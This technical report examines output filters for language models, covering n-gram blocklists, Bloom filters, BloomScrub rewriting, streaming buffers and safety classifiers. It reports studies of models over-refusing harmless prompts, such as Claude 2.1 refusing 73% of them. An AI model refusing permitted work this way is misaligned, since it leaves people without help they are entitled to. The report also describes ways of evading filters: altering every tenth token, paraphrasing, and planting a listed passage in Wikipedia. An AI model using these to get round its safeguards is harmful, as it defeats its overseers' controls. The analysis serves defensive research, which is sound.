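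Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the harmless prompts and an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%, but newer models generally refused fewer. Models that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They calculated this correlation from about 1,000 of the hardest prompts, which they had chosen because several leading models refused them.

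Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such relationship among 21 open models. Over-refusal on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and its correlation with harmful answers was close to zero (−0.03). The studies may disagree partly because they define safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted only refusals of harmful prompts as safe, while Al Hasan and Biswas also accepted answers that avoided the harm. Safety does not require high over-refusal, since Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.80% of harmless prompts and answered only 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely.

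Single words seem to trigger some refusals. Llama 3 8B declined to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. In a test on harmless prompts about different groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

More recent models still vary widely in how often they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three, with the same task but different target proteins: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one that was a toxin or came from a tightly regulated organism. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, but they cover all three kinds of target, so they don't measure over-refusal alone.

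The researchers measured how well each model told the targets apart by subtracting its refusal rate for the ordinary proteins from its rate for the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dangerous requests, so newer models evidently don't always refuse less.

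Weidener and colleagues also found signs that some refusals came from a filter. In a separate test with 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, every refusal from Anthropic's models was a content-filter block rather than a written reply. When the researchers changed the general instructions given to five models, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. A filter outside the model would respond just as little to changes in instructions, and changing the model wouldn't reduce such blocks.

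Other studies measure filters directly. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) placed two small trained classifiers in front of a language model and sent them medical questions. Both blocked over 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard 3 1B also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma 2B. The blocked questions never reached the language model, so all of the blocks came from the filters.

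Ordinary tests can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Two of the defences caused refusals in fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding problems, but they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. An operator who calibrates a matching filter only on everyday conversations could miss the same problem, so the harmless test texts should include borderline ones.

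### What the benchmarks imply for semantic matching

These benchmarks contain requests, whereas an output filter compares answers, so refusal rates measured on them can't serve as the filter's false positive rate. They do help to show which harmless subjects are likely to trigger false positives.

In a study of models that accept both images and text, Li and Zhan (2026, *Safe Responses Matter*) argue that judging requests is a major cause of over-refusal. A model may respond to a harmful request with a refusal, a warning or legal advice, all of which are safe to show. A filter that checks only the request blocks these responses, but one that checks the response can let them through.

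Examining the response doesn't guarantee less over-refusal. In *Beyond the Prompt*, a classifier that used signals from the response raised over-refusal on XSTest. A matching filter could also flag a refusal that repeats too much of the dangerous request.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of harmless prompt that look dangerous, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions, historical discussion and professional questions. Some of these prompts have answers that don't look dangerous. For example, instructions for killing a frozen computer process are about computers, so their embedding should be far from that of any passage about violence. But a useful answer to a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting describes the methods used, and may closely resemble a guide for thieves in the set of known harmful text.

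The protein requests would probably be even harder. The answers for a harmless protein and for a toxin could follow the same steps and differ mainly in the name of the target. An embedding that mostly captures the topic would place them close together, and the edit distance between them would be small.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also provides some indirect evidence from inside language models. The researchers measured how strongly training on one prompt affects a model's response to another, and found a large effect between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. After they trained two models to refuse harmful requests, the models rejected more than 90% of those requests but also more than 20% of the harmless look-alikes. An extra stage of training that pushed the two groups apart reduced this over-refusal.

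This measure of similarity differs from the cosine similarity a filter would use, and the models weren't encoders. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that encoders struggle to separate an instruction from its negation. A semantic filter without contrasting safe examples would probably flag much of the legitimate discussion of a listed subject.

### Removing harmless text from the blocklist

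The most direct way to prevent false positives from stock phrases, names and ordinary passages is to delete from the blocklist every n-gram that also occurs in a benign reference corpus. But the filter may then miss altered copies of harmful text that the deleted n-grams would have caught.

If a model writes "hot" instead of "warm" in the stand-in passage, the only two of the seven 5-grams that still match are "water and let it stand" and "and let it stand overnight". If the operator has deleted those two because they also appear in a collection of cookbooks, the other five still catch an exact copy, but the altered version gets through.

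In the extreme case, a dangerous passage consists entirely of phrases that are harmless individually, and their order makes it dangerous. Subtraction would then remove the whole passage from the list. Longer n-grams reduce this risk because a long run of words is less likely to occur in harmless text by coincidence, but they also leave more stock phrases on the list.

The reference corpus may contain harmful text. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl are toxic. At that rate, a sample of a million pages would include about 41,000 toxic pages. If one of them is a copy of a manual on the blocklist, subtracting the corpus removes that manual from the blocklist.

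Deleting phrases from the filter just because they occur in many documents could remove the passages that a model is most likely to repeat, since popular harmful texts also have many copies. Barmina and colleagues looked up the first 50 tokens of long copied passages in the training data and found median counts of 4 to 149 occurrences, depending on the model, corpus and type of prompt.

The surrounding text can help distinguish a stock phrase from a passage in a copied manual, because the stock phrase appears in a different context each time, while the passage has the same sentences before and after it in every copy. An operator could remove duplicate pages from the reference corpus before counting, and have a person check any listed passage that would lose most of its n-grams.

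If the reference corpus is in a Bloom filter, a lookup error removes a harmful n-gram from the blocklist, rather than blocking a harmless answer as lookup errors usually do. An error rate of 1% would remove about one in a hundred of the n-grams specific to harmful text. That matters little when the neighbouring n-grams overlap, but more if the operator has stored only a few entries for each passage.

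### Exempting chosen sources

Ippolito and colleagues suggest excluding from the index any source that a model may acceptably repeat, such as Wikipedia and legal documents. A safety filter could similarly ignore any match that also appears in an approved source. This would let through the names of laws, standard licences and famous quotations. It would also have let through the 1,170 characters about black holes that Claude 3 Opus copied from Wikipedia in tests by Aerni and colleagues.

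An exemption is easier to audit than automatic subtraction because a person chose each source. The operator can also limit the exemption to particular documents, such as the text of a law or a table of official names.

Exempting text from trusted sources is risky because those sources can quote harmful ones. A court judgment may reproduce part of an extremist manual, and a scientific archive may include papers with dangerous methods. If the exemption covers every string in the source, the model can repeat the quoted passage. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could insert a passage from the list of harmful text there and wait for the operator to update the approved copy. Using a fixed, reviewed version would prevent this attack.

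Exempting sources does nothing for a newly written warning or news report, since its wording isn't in any approved document.

### A second check by a classifier

A trained classifier can examine each flagged answer and decide whether it is harmful. This is the only one of these remedies that addresses legitimate discussion, because the classifier can consider how the whole answer uses the matched passage. *PGuard* (2026), a safety system from Alibaba, has a similar option. A small component scores all the text using the language model's internal signals, and only flagged text goes to a slower model for closer review.

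The filter in the earlier example flags 90 harmful and about 1,000 harmless outputs in every million. If a classifier then checks the flagged outputs and correctly classifies 95% of each group, about 86 harmful and 50 harmless outputs remain blocked. The share of blocks that are correct rises from 8% to 63%, but four or five more harmful outputs get through.

The 5% error rate is probably optimistic, because flagged outputs are harder to judge than average ones. If the classifier wrongly confirms 20% of the harmless outputs, 200 of them remain blocked and only 30% of the blocks are correct.

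Some classifiers handle misleading words well. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter, which wrongly flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Those prompts are short, though, and a long answer that contains part of a listed document could be harder to classify.

A second check helps most when its mistakes differ from the filter's. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with a blocklist of sexual vocabulary that ignores context. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the classifiers scored about 0.5 and the third, Llama Guard, scored 0.25. Such blocklists also remove sex education and other harmless writing, so a classifier that reacts to the same words may confirm the list's mistakes.

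If a classifier decides which flagged outputs to release, the operator should test it on both harmless and harmful outputs that the matching filter has flagged. The test needs harmful outputs because the classifier might wrongly release a recipe presented as a news report or a safety warning.

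## What the system does after a match

After a filter finds a match, and perhaps a classifier confirms it, the system's response determines how badly a false positive affects the user and how long everyone waits for an answer.

| Response | Cost of a false positive to the user | Added delay | Text to hide until the check is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the next token | A wrong or odd word, with no warning | Almost none | None |
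| Generate again | Different and sometimes clumsier wording | The time to write the passage again | Everything back to the start of the match |
| Rewrite the matching part | Loss of the exact wording | One or more extra passes by a language model | The whole part that may need rewriting |
| Refuse | Loss of the answer | None beyond the check | At least the match |
| Show the source | An unnecessary notice | A short lookup | None |
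| Send for review | A long wait, and a stranger reading the conversation | Minutes to days | The whole answer, unless review happens afterwards |

A refusal is the most disruptive response to a match, but the user knows about it and can rephrase the question or complain. Suppressing a token can change a date or quantity in an answer that otherwise looks normal.

### Text already on the user's screen

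Most chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it. An application can delete text from the screen later, but by then the user may have read or copied it.

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as it stood in 2024, describes two ways to handle this. By default, the service collects the output in chunks and releases each chunk after checking it. Approved customers can choose to display text immediately while the filter runs in the background. A warning then arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and Microsoft advises customers to have their applications redact what users have already seen. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the opening words reach the application before the filter flags a stretch of almost 1,000 characters and stops the answer. The stand-in passage has only 57 characters, so a user could read all of it before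 such a warning arrived.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the same two modes. According to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the immediate mode blocks only the chunks that come after a detection, and it can't mask sensitive information. *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of 50 characters between checks for AWS's agents. The stand-in passage is longer than that, so a matching filter would have to search across chunk boundaries.

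Exact matching needs only a short buffer. If a filter acts on any ten-token match, the software can hold back the latest nine tokens and display the rest. When a tenth token completes a match, the user hasn't seen any of the other nine. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, this delays the text by about a fifth of a second, while waiting for a complete answer of 458 tokens would take about nine seconds.

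Classifiers have more trouble with unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) notes that many need the complete answer, which slows the service, while repeatedly checking partial answers wastes computation. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) trained a classifier to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are. It scored 81.9 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 80.4 for an existing streaming classifier. A word-for-word match doesn't require a forecast, because later text can't undo it. Later text can still change whether the match matters, for example by turning a recipe into a warning.

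An operator might hold back the beginning of an answer longer than the rest. He et al. found that copying from novels was concentrated near the start of the output. But they gave the models excerpts to continue, and a chatbot that begins with a polite introduction may start copying later.

### Suppressing one token or going back

MemFree suppresses only the token that would complete a listed n-gram, so the model can continue copying afterwards. With n = 10, changing every tenth token avoids every match and leaves the rest of the copy intact.

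The forced change can also fall inside a name. If the last word of "Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development" would complete a listed n-gram, the model has to write another word, such as "Growth", and so names an organization that doesn't exist.

*CopyBench* (2024) tested MemFree on four Llama models and found that it eliminated literal copying but did little to reduce non-literal copying, such as reuse of a novel's events. When the filter's list consists of dangerous instructions, non-literal copying matters most.

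Another option is to go back to where the match began and let the model choose a different path. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built such a system to remove overused phrases, such as "voice barely above a whisper", from fiction. It works as follows:

1. The software checks the output after every token and acts only once a complete listed phrase has appeared.
2. It returns to the first token of the phrase and multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
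3. The model picks again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely.

With s = 0.1, the first token becomes a tenth as likely before the software rescales the probabilities. If the model picks it again, the system lets the phrase through, so a user who asks for an essay about tapestries can get the word "tapestry". A safety filter would have to ban the phrase strictly or refuse at that point.

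Going back did less damage to the writing than banning tokens everywhere. To ban "catatonic" by its first token, "cat", the software has to ban every other word that starts with the same token. With 8,000 listed patterns, this kind of ban reduced the writing quality of Gemma 3 12B, an open model, to 28 out of 100. The system that goes back removed all the listed patterns and scored slightly better than the unfiltered model. (MemFree avoids the worst of this problem because it bans a token only after particular preceding words.)

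The drawback was speed, which fell by 69–96%. A model that normally writes 50 tokens per second would write between 2 and 16. Overused phrases can force hundreds of restarts in one text, but passages from a blocklist of dangerous documents should be rare, so most answers would not be slowed. A bigger concern is that the user's request hasn't changed, so a model that goes back to the start of the flour recipe will probably explain the same recipe in other words.

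### How BloomScrub rewrites an answer

BloomScrub, the method that *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* proposes, checks for long quotes and has a language model reword them. Marone and Van Durme, who built the Bloom filter for the Pile, are among the researchers behind it. The filter holds copyrighted text, cut into n-grams of 25 characters. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model writes an answer.
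2. The software looks up every run of 25 characters in the Bloom filter.
3. It merges adjacent hits into quotes. For example, 32 hits in a row make one quote of 56 characters.
4. If a quote is too long, a language model receives an instruction to reword the copied text while preserving its meaning.
5. The software checks the new version, and the loop continues for up to five rewrites.
6. If a quote above the limit still remains, the system refuses to answer.

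Suppose the stand-in passage is in the filter and the limit is 50 characters. An exact copy is 56 characters long, which is over the limit. The rewriter might produce "Combine the flour with warm water and let it rest until morning". The longest run this shares with the passage is 38 characters, from the space before "the" to the space after "it", so the answer passes.

The n-grams are 25 characters long, half the length of those in the Pile filter, so coincidental matches are more common. But a few of these matches in a row don't add up to a quote above the limit.

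As with OLMoTrace's highlights, merging can join pieces of different documents into a quote that none of them contains in full. This causes an unnecessary rewrite but doesn't let a copy through.

### What the guarantee covers

The system either refuses to answer or releases an answer in which no word-for-word quote from the indexed text exceeds the limit. This holds for every answer, not just on average.

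The system blocks long quotes even if the rewriter is poor. A Bloom filter never misses an n-gram that was added to it, so a long quote always produces an unbroken run of hits, and the system refuses to answer if the quote is still there after five rewrites. A poor rewriter leads to more refusals, as do false hits.

The guarantee has four conditions:

- **The text is in the index.** Microsoft warns, for example, that its own detector for protected code covers GitHub only up to April 6, 2023.
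- **The software normalizes both texts in the same way.**
- **The limit is at least 25 characters**, because the filter can't detect anything shorter.
- **The filter holds every overlapping n-gram.** If it holds only non-overlapping ones, as the Pile filter did, up to 24 characters at each end of a quote can go uncounted. The operator then has to set the limit 48 characters lower to keep the same promise.

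The guarantee does not cover near matches or paraphrases. A copy with one changed character in every 25 produces no hits. An answer could also consist entirely of quotes just under the limit. "Certified" therefore refers only to the length of exact quotes, and a court could still find that a released answer infringes copyright.

### The tests on news text

The researchers tested BloomScrub on two news datasets, NewsSpan and NewsQA. They compared it with no filter, MemFree, R-CAD and a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) not to reproduce copyrighted text. They measured the longest copied stretch, the quality of the answers and how well the model answered questions about the news.

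R-CAD, short for reversed context-aware decoding, compares the model's token probabilities with and without a listed passage in the prompt. Tokens that become more likely when the passage is included are probably part of a copy, so the software makes them less likely. For example, if the probability of "water" rises from 60% to 95% when the flour recipe is in the prompt, R-CAD lowers it. Wei and colleagues recommend the method only for memorized text, not for text already in the prompt.

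BloomScrub reduced the risk of long quotes and kept the answers useful. The older methods helped on average, but some answers still contained long quotes, which an average can easily hide. If 999 answers each have a longest match of 20 characters and one has a match of 1,000, the average is about 21. That one answer is the most likely to lead to a lawsuit, and in a safety filter it could contain a page of a weapons manual.

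MemFree and R-CAD also spoiled some of the text, as expected, because they push the model away from its preferred tokens without regard to the rest of the sentence. A rewriter can change the whole sentence, so it has more ways to avoid a match and keep the grammar intact. It still can't reword a name, and long names were among the matches that remained after rewriting. "National Counterintelligence and Security Center" has 48 characters, enough for 24 hits in a row. The limit therefore has to be longer than the names the service's users need.

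He and colleagues later tested the same three alternatives on novels, with similar results. The system prompt didn't remove three quarters of the avoidable copying with any of the six pairs of models, and it slightly increased copying with Qwen 2.5 72B. R-CAD removed that much with four pairs. In those four, web sources supported 36–46% of the claims in the model's biographies, compared with 52–56% for the researchers' own method. They didn't test BloomScrub.

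With no safeguard, Llama 3.1 70B took 181 milliseconds to produce its first token. It took 186 with MemFree and 224 with R-CAD, which also halved the writing speed because the model has to run twice for every token.

BloomScrub causes a different kind of delay, which depends on whether the answer contains long quotes. An answer without them needs only the lookups, but the service still has to hold the text back in case a quote appears near the end. A flagged answer needs at least one rewrite. At 50 tokens per second, five rewrites of a 458-token answer would add about 46 seconds. Rewriting only the affected sentences would be much faster.

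### Rewording dangerous instructions

If BloomScrub rewords a paragraph copied from a newspaper, the copied expression is gone and the facts remain. That suits copyright law, and the reader still gets the information. A false positive costs little unless the user needs the exact words of a contract, a poem or a quotation. (A reworded sentence that keeps its quotation marks is worse, because it attributes to someone words they never used.)

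When the matched text gives dangerous instructions, a rewrite that preserves their meaning is a failure. For example, "Combine the flour with warm water and let it rest until morning" satisfies the 50-character limit, but anyone who follows it gets the same dough as with the original wording. The rewriter followed its prompt to preserve the meaning, and it may even have made the instructions clearer.

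The rewritten answer is also harder to detect. The original output contained a match that the software could have logged, blocked or passed to a reviewer. The new wording no longer resembles the listed document, so a second matching filter would probably miss it. Zhang, Hu and Wan point out in *SCOPE* that copyright defences based on matching tokens may overlook paraphrases, which rewriting for safety would produce deliberately.

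An operator could give the rewriter a different prompt, for example to remove quantities, temperatures and the order of steps but keep the general subject. This might help a student who wants to know what a listed process is for, but it would be hard to check whether the rewrite had worked. BloomScrub's loop is reliable because the Bloom filter measures the shared wording that the rewriter is supposed to remove. A Bloom filter can't measure whether an answer still contains enough detail to be dangerous, so a classifier or a person would have to check, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

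Suppressing tokens is no safer, because the operator can't control whether the changed word is one that the recipe depends on.

### Choosing a response for each kind of text

**Copyrighted prose** suits rewriting, with refusal as a last resort. Few other kinds of listed text do.

For public code, showing the source, as Copilot can do, is often better. GitHub notes that a programmer may want to credit the author, study other solutions or use the original library. Matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences, so the programmer can't always tell from the notice who deserves credit. If the match were to a weapons manual, showing the source would tell the user where to find the rest of it, so a safety filter should give document numbers only to reviewers.

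**Dangerous instructions** call for a refusal. The software should hold back enough text to keep the match off the screen, stop the model, and withhold the rest of the answer. Leaving the earlier text in place or letting the model continue could still give the user part of the procedure.

A refusal should at least tell the user that a filter intervened. Otherwise, a lawyer who asks a model to quote from an uploaded contract might see the answer break off mid-sentence and not know why. Stop codes can help applications explain the interruption. For example, Google Cloud's *FinishReason* distinguishes answers stopped for safety from those flagged for "unauthorized citations".

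**Extremist propaganda** falls in between. Much of its effect comes from its wording, so a neutral summary may be acceptable where a copy is not. Historians and journalists have good reasons to ask for a summary. Having the model write a new one from the user's question is safer than having it reword the propaganda, since a close rewording could keep the appeal to violence.

**Uncertain matches**, such as a high similarity score or a row of hits that might be a name, shouldn't lead directly to a refusal. The system can run a second automatic check in a moment, but a human reviewer is too slow for a live conversation. The filter in the earlier example flags about 1,090 outputs per million, which would take reviewers about 55 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers are more useful afterwards, when they can handle complaints, read a sample of the blocked answers and remove harmless passages from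 the list.

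## How much harmful output text matching can catch

A well-chosen response helps only with the harmful outputs that the filter finds. The case for a matching filter has four premises:

1. Some harmful outputs reproduce known documents.
2. People can collect those documents in advance.
3. Software can detect the reproduction.
4. Blocking it reduces harm.

The share of harmful outputs that a filter catches is the product of three numbers: the share that reproduce an existing document, the share of those copies that the list covers, and the share of covered copies that the filter detects. If these are 20%, 50% and 90%, the filter catches 9% of harmful outputs. Raising detection to 99% would add less than one percentage point, while extending the list to cover 90% of the copies would raise the total to about 16%. These numbers are invented. The share of harmful outputs that reproduce an existing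 document is the hardest to estimate because studies of copying also count harmless text.

### Copied text and new text

Current models can recite some text from memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine of them on 30 genuine riddles, giving them the first 40% of the words and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and GPT-5.4 and three other models completed 27–30%. Qwen3.5 397B completed only one, though it closely paraphrased many others. Riddles are short and often famous, so the rates would probably be much lower for a long manual.

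Models reproduce books less readily. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if the model gives it a higher probability than any original passage in a newer book by the same author. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the model is likely to produce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts, even if each prompt contains the 50 tokens just before the passage. The researchers found almost no memorization of *Killer Instinct*, another novel in the training data.

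A model may also reproduce a different document from the one in the prompt. When Barmina and colleagues gave base models the first 50 tokens of a training document, only 1.0–2.2% of the outputs continued with its next 50 tokens. Most of the long copied passages came from other documents, so a filter has to search its whole list, not just the document a user seems to want.

Text matching can catch harmful outputs copied from known documents, but not harmful text that a model composes itself. This gap grows as models improve, since a model that understands a procedure doesn't need to recite it. Matching is still useful as long as some harmful outputs are copies. Copies may also be more dangerous than the average harmful output, because a tested manual is more reliable than instructions a model has put together itself, though this difference shrinks as models make fewer mistakes.

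### Gaps in the list

Even lists compiled by specialists have gaps. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *understanding hash list sizes*, the organization's archive of verified terrorist and violent extremist material holds 53,990 files, from which it has made 213,512 hashes. Nobody knows how much such material exists, so the archive's size is a poor measure of its coverage. The organization also notes that context often determines whether an item breaks a platform's rules or the law.

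Some gaps come from the rules for inclusion, which can exclude harmful text that a list's maintainers already know about. In 2021 GIFCT explained that three far-right attackers' manifestos didn't meet the criteria for its shared database. One was by the Christchurch attacker, and the El Paso shooter had cited it as a direct inspiration.

A list also needs updating as groups and their material change. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes a working group that re-examined the criteria and proposed ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to carry out the recommendations during 2025.

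A model can't have memorized a document written after its training data ended, so the list needs to be updated with newer documents only if the model can search the web or users can paste text into the prompt. The list may also miss a smaller share of memorized documents than of harmful documents overall, because models tend to memorize text that has many copies, and such documents are the easiest to find and list.

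### Rewording and other sources

Verbatim checks miss reworded reproductions. Scoring text for near matches and similar meaning catches some of them but also produces more false positives. The third premise is about as secure as it could be for unaltered copies of listed text, since a correctly built index finds every copy above the threshold.

There are two objections to the fourth premise. One is that a user who is refused can look elsewhere. If the document is on the first page of search results, blocking it does little except stop the service from supplying it. Blocking achieves more when websites have taken the document down, because asking a model that memorized it may then be one of the easiest ways to get it.

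The other objection is that dangerous instructions work in any wording, so the system has to refuse the request instead of rewording the answer. Even then, the filter does not catch a later answer that explains the same procedure in other words.

### Completing text that wasn't in the training data

Removing harmful documents before training might seem to make an output filter unnecessary. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether removal stops a model from writing the removed text. They used ordinary web pages:

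1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and recorded each passage whose other 25 tokens it wrote exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted matches to these passages from the training data.
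4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and tested it on the same passages.

The deletion software slid a 50-token window over the data and deleted any window that shared an n-gram with a recorded passage. With n = 50 it deleted only exact copies, while with n = 5 it needed just five matching tokens in a row. The researchers repeated the experiment with several values of n and four model sizes, two of which are in the table.

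| n | Training text deleted | Passages still completed, 1.6 billion parameters | Passages still completed, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 31% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

After exact deletion, the 1.6-billion-parameter model could still complete about 60,700 of the passages. The strictest filter reduced that to about 1,650 but deleted nearly a third of the training data. Matching on ten tokens looks like a much better compromise.

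Near copies explain most of the surviving completions. The researchers searched the original training data for text within 20 token edits of a few randomly chosen passages and found near copies of each one. One passage came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with a word missing or different capitals, so an exact filter would not remove those pages.

The stricter filters left mainly predictable patterns, such as multiplication tables and alphabetical lists of US states. A model can continue these without having seen the particular page. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had creatively composed a passage that happened to match.

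*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) provides further evidence that repeated near copies strengthen a model's memory of a passage. It planted copies of a passage in training data and measured how well a test detected whether the model had seen the passage, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One exact copy gave a score of 0.59, and ten gave 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each of the ten copies lowered the score only to 0.87, and replacing about a third of the tokens lowered it to 0.68.

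The main result held up when *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the test as one of ten experiments in a single training run. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 74.4% of the sequences, none of which it had seen word for word. The model and training data differed from those in the original test, so it is hard to say why the share was higher than 40%.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could cause such completions deliberately. They altered a recent text so that the new versions shared no n-grams of the chosen length with the original, then fine-tuned existing models on those versions. Many of the models then reproduced the original almost or entirely word for word, and larger models generally did so more easily.

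### What follows for removal before training

A model may still be able to write a manual even if the developer deletes every exact copy from the training data. The developer also has to look for near copies and quotations, and a filter strict enough to catch nearly all of them may delete a lot of harmless text.

The same limit applies to unlearning, which is meant to remove something a trained model has learned. Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted text. Liu and colleagues retrained a model this way, and it still produced the text.

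An output filter covers this gap well. The completions matched the passages word for word, so a filter with those passages on its list would have caught them regardless of the model's training data. The filter would have to either use a match threshold of 25 tokens or fewer or count the prompt's words as part of the match.

Removing harmful training data is still worthwhile, especially for models that other people will run without the developer's filter. It can take little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier in their two-stage pipeline used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing that model's weights.

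### Whether a match proves memorization

A match proves that the output contains listed text, but not that the listed document was in the training data. The model may have learned the passage from a near copy, continued a predictable pattern or copied the prompt.

Cooper and colleagues object to drawing a broader conclusion from the experiment, and much of the dispute is about what counts as having trained on a text. They argue that a model trained on a near copy has in effect seen the text, so completing it is still evidence of memorization. This seems right for the Sixth Amendment but wrong for the multiplication tables, which a model could complete by following the pattern.

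The length of the match matters too. Cooper and colleagues found many coincidental matches at ten tokens and hardly any at 50. The completions in the main experiment were between these lengths, at 25 tokens. Liu and colleagues report similar results for 50-token completions, but the percentages they print are identical to those for the 25-token test, which may be a copying error.

An unusual prompt can also produce a misleading match. Cooper and colleagues found short prompts that made Llama 2 13B write a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method worked for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

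### Matching compared with a trained classifier

A filter can block a copied passage however the model learned it, but it misses harmful text that matches nothing on its list, which trained classifiers can recognize. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 15 classifiers on 945 replies in Russian, about 61 of which were harmful. The table shows results for five of the classifiers.

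| Classifier | Harmful replies detected | Harmless replies flagged | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 84% | 3% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 74% | under 0.5% | 153 ms |
| SingGuard-2B | 72% | 1% | 53 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 57% | under 0.5% | 72 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 31% | 5% | 86 ms |

These figures are rough. With so few harmful replies, the top classifier's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 91%. The researchers built that classifier themselves and used this test set during development, which probably inflates its score. They also gave every classifier the replies without the questions, in a format meant for users' messages.

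The classifiers' main advantage is that they can catch new harmful text. Nobody ran a matching filter on these replies, but one would have missed every reply that shared no passage with its list. Even Llama Guard 4, the weakest classifier in the table, would do better than a matching filter on newly written text.

Classifiers can produce many more false positives, though. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, with its unrounded false positive rate of 2.6%, would flag about 26,000 harmless outputs per million while catching 84 of the 100 harmful ones. Systems built for heavy use do far better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 in every million conversations if each conversation counts once. The system used one-fortieth as much computation as the paper's baseline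 classifier.

**Explainability** is an advantage of matching. HiveTraceGuard-Pro returns "safe" or "unsafe" with no reason or category. A matching filter can show the matched passage and the document it came from, so a reviewer can check whether the match is real and whether the document belongs on the list.

A list is also easier to update. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that fine-tuned classifiers need new training data and retraining whenever the rules change. An operator can add a document to an index in minutes, and the change affects only outputs that share the document's wording. *Class-RAG*'s library of examples is similarly quick to update and has wider coverage.

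Some newer classifiers can apply a written policy without retraining, which narrows the gap. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to two safety models. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed set of categories, did worse than the general-purpose model they used for comparison. Shieldstral, which was designed to accept new policies, found a large share of the harmful posts but flagged too many harmless ones.

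Checking an answer against known harmful text takes little computing time. At the speed of the Bloom filter lookups in the MemFree experiment, a 458-token answer takes about 2 milliseconds on one processor core, while the 15 classifiers took between 14 and 243 milliseconds per check. But experts must find and review documents for as long as the filter runs. Indexing a whole training set also takes a lot of computing time. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000–70,000 processor hours for their largest corpus.

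### Where matching works best

Matching works best on fixed documents whose exact text matters, such as an attacker's manifesto or a propaganda magazine. These documents circulate unchanged among supporters, and much of their influence depends on the author's own words. They are also long and distinctive, so the operator can set a high threshold and still catch substantial quotations.

Matching also suits **urgent additions**. GIFCT has procedures to speed up the removal of footage after a live-streamed attack, and by 2021 its database included hashes related to three such attacks. In GIFCT (2026), YouTube's Leslie Miller calls the role of the database and the organization's incident response framework critical.

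An AI company could respond in a similar way when an attacker publishes a manifesto. The model won't have been trained on the text yet, but a search tool could fetch it, or a user could paste a copy and ask for a translation. Once the operator had indexed the document, the filter could block word-for-word copies, but it couldn't block a translation unless the list included one. A document added in a hurry will probably contain ordinary passages, so the operator could start with a high matching threshold and lower it after testing the new entry on harmless text.

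The other good use of text matching is in **audits that need a named source**. Barmina and colleagues tested their search tool on 360 passages from indexed documents. It found the full text every time and listed the right source for 357. The other three passages occurred in more than ten documents, and the tool lists at most ten.

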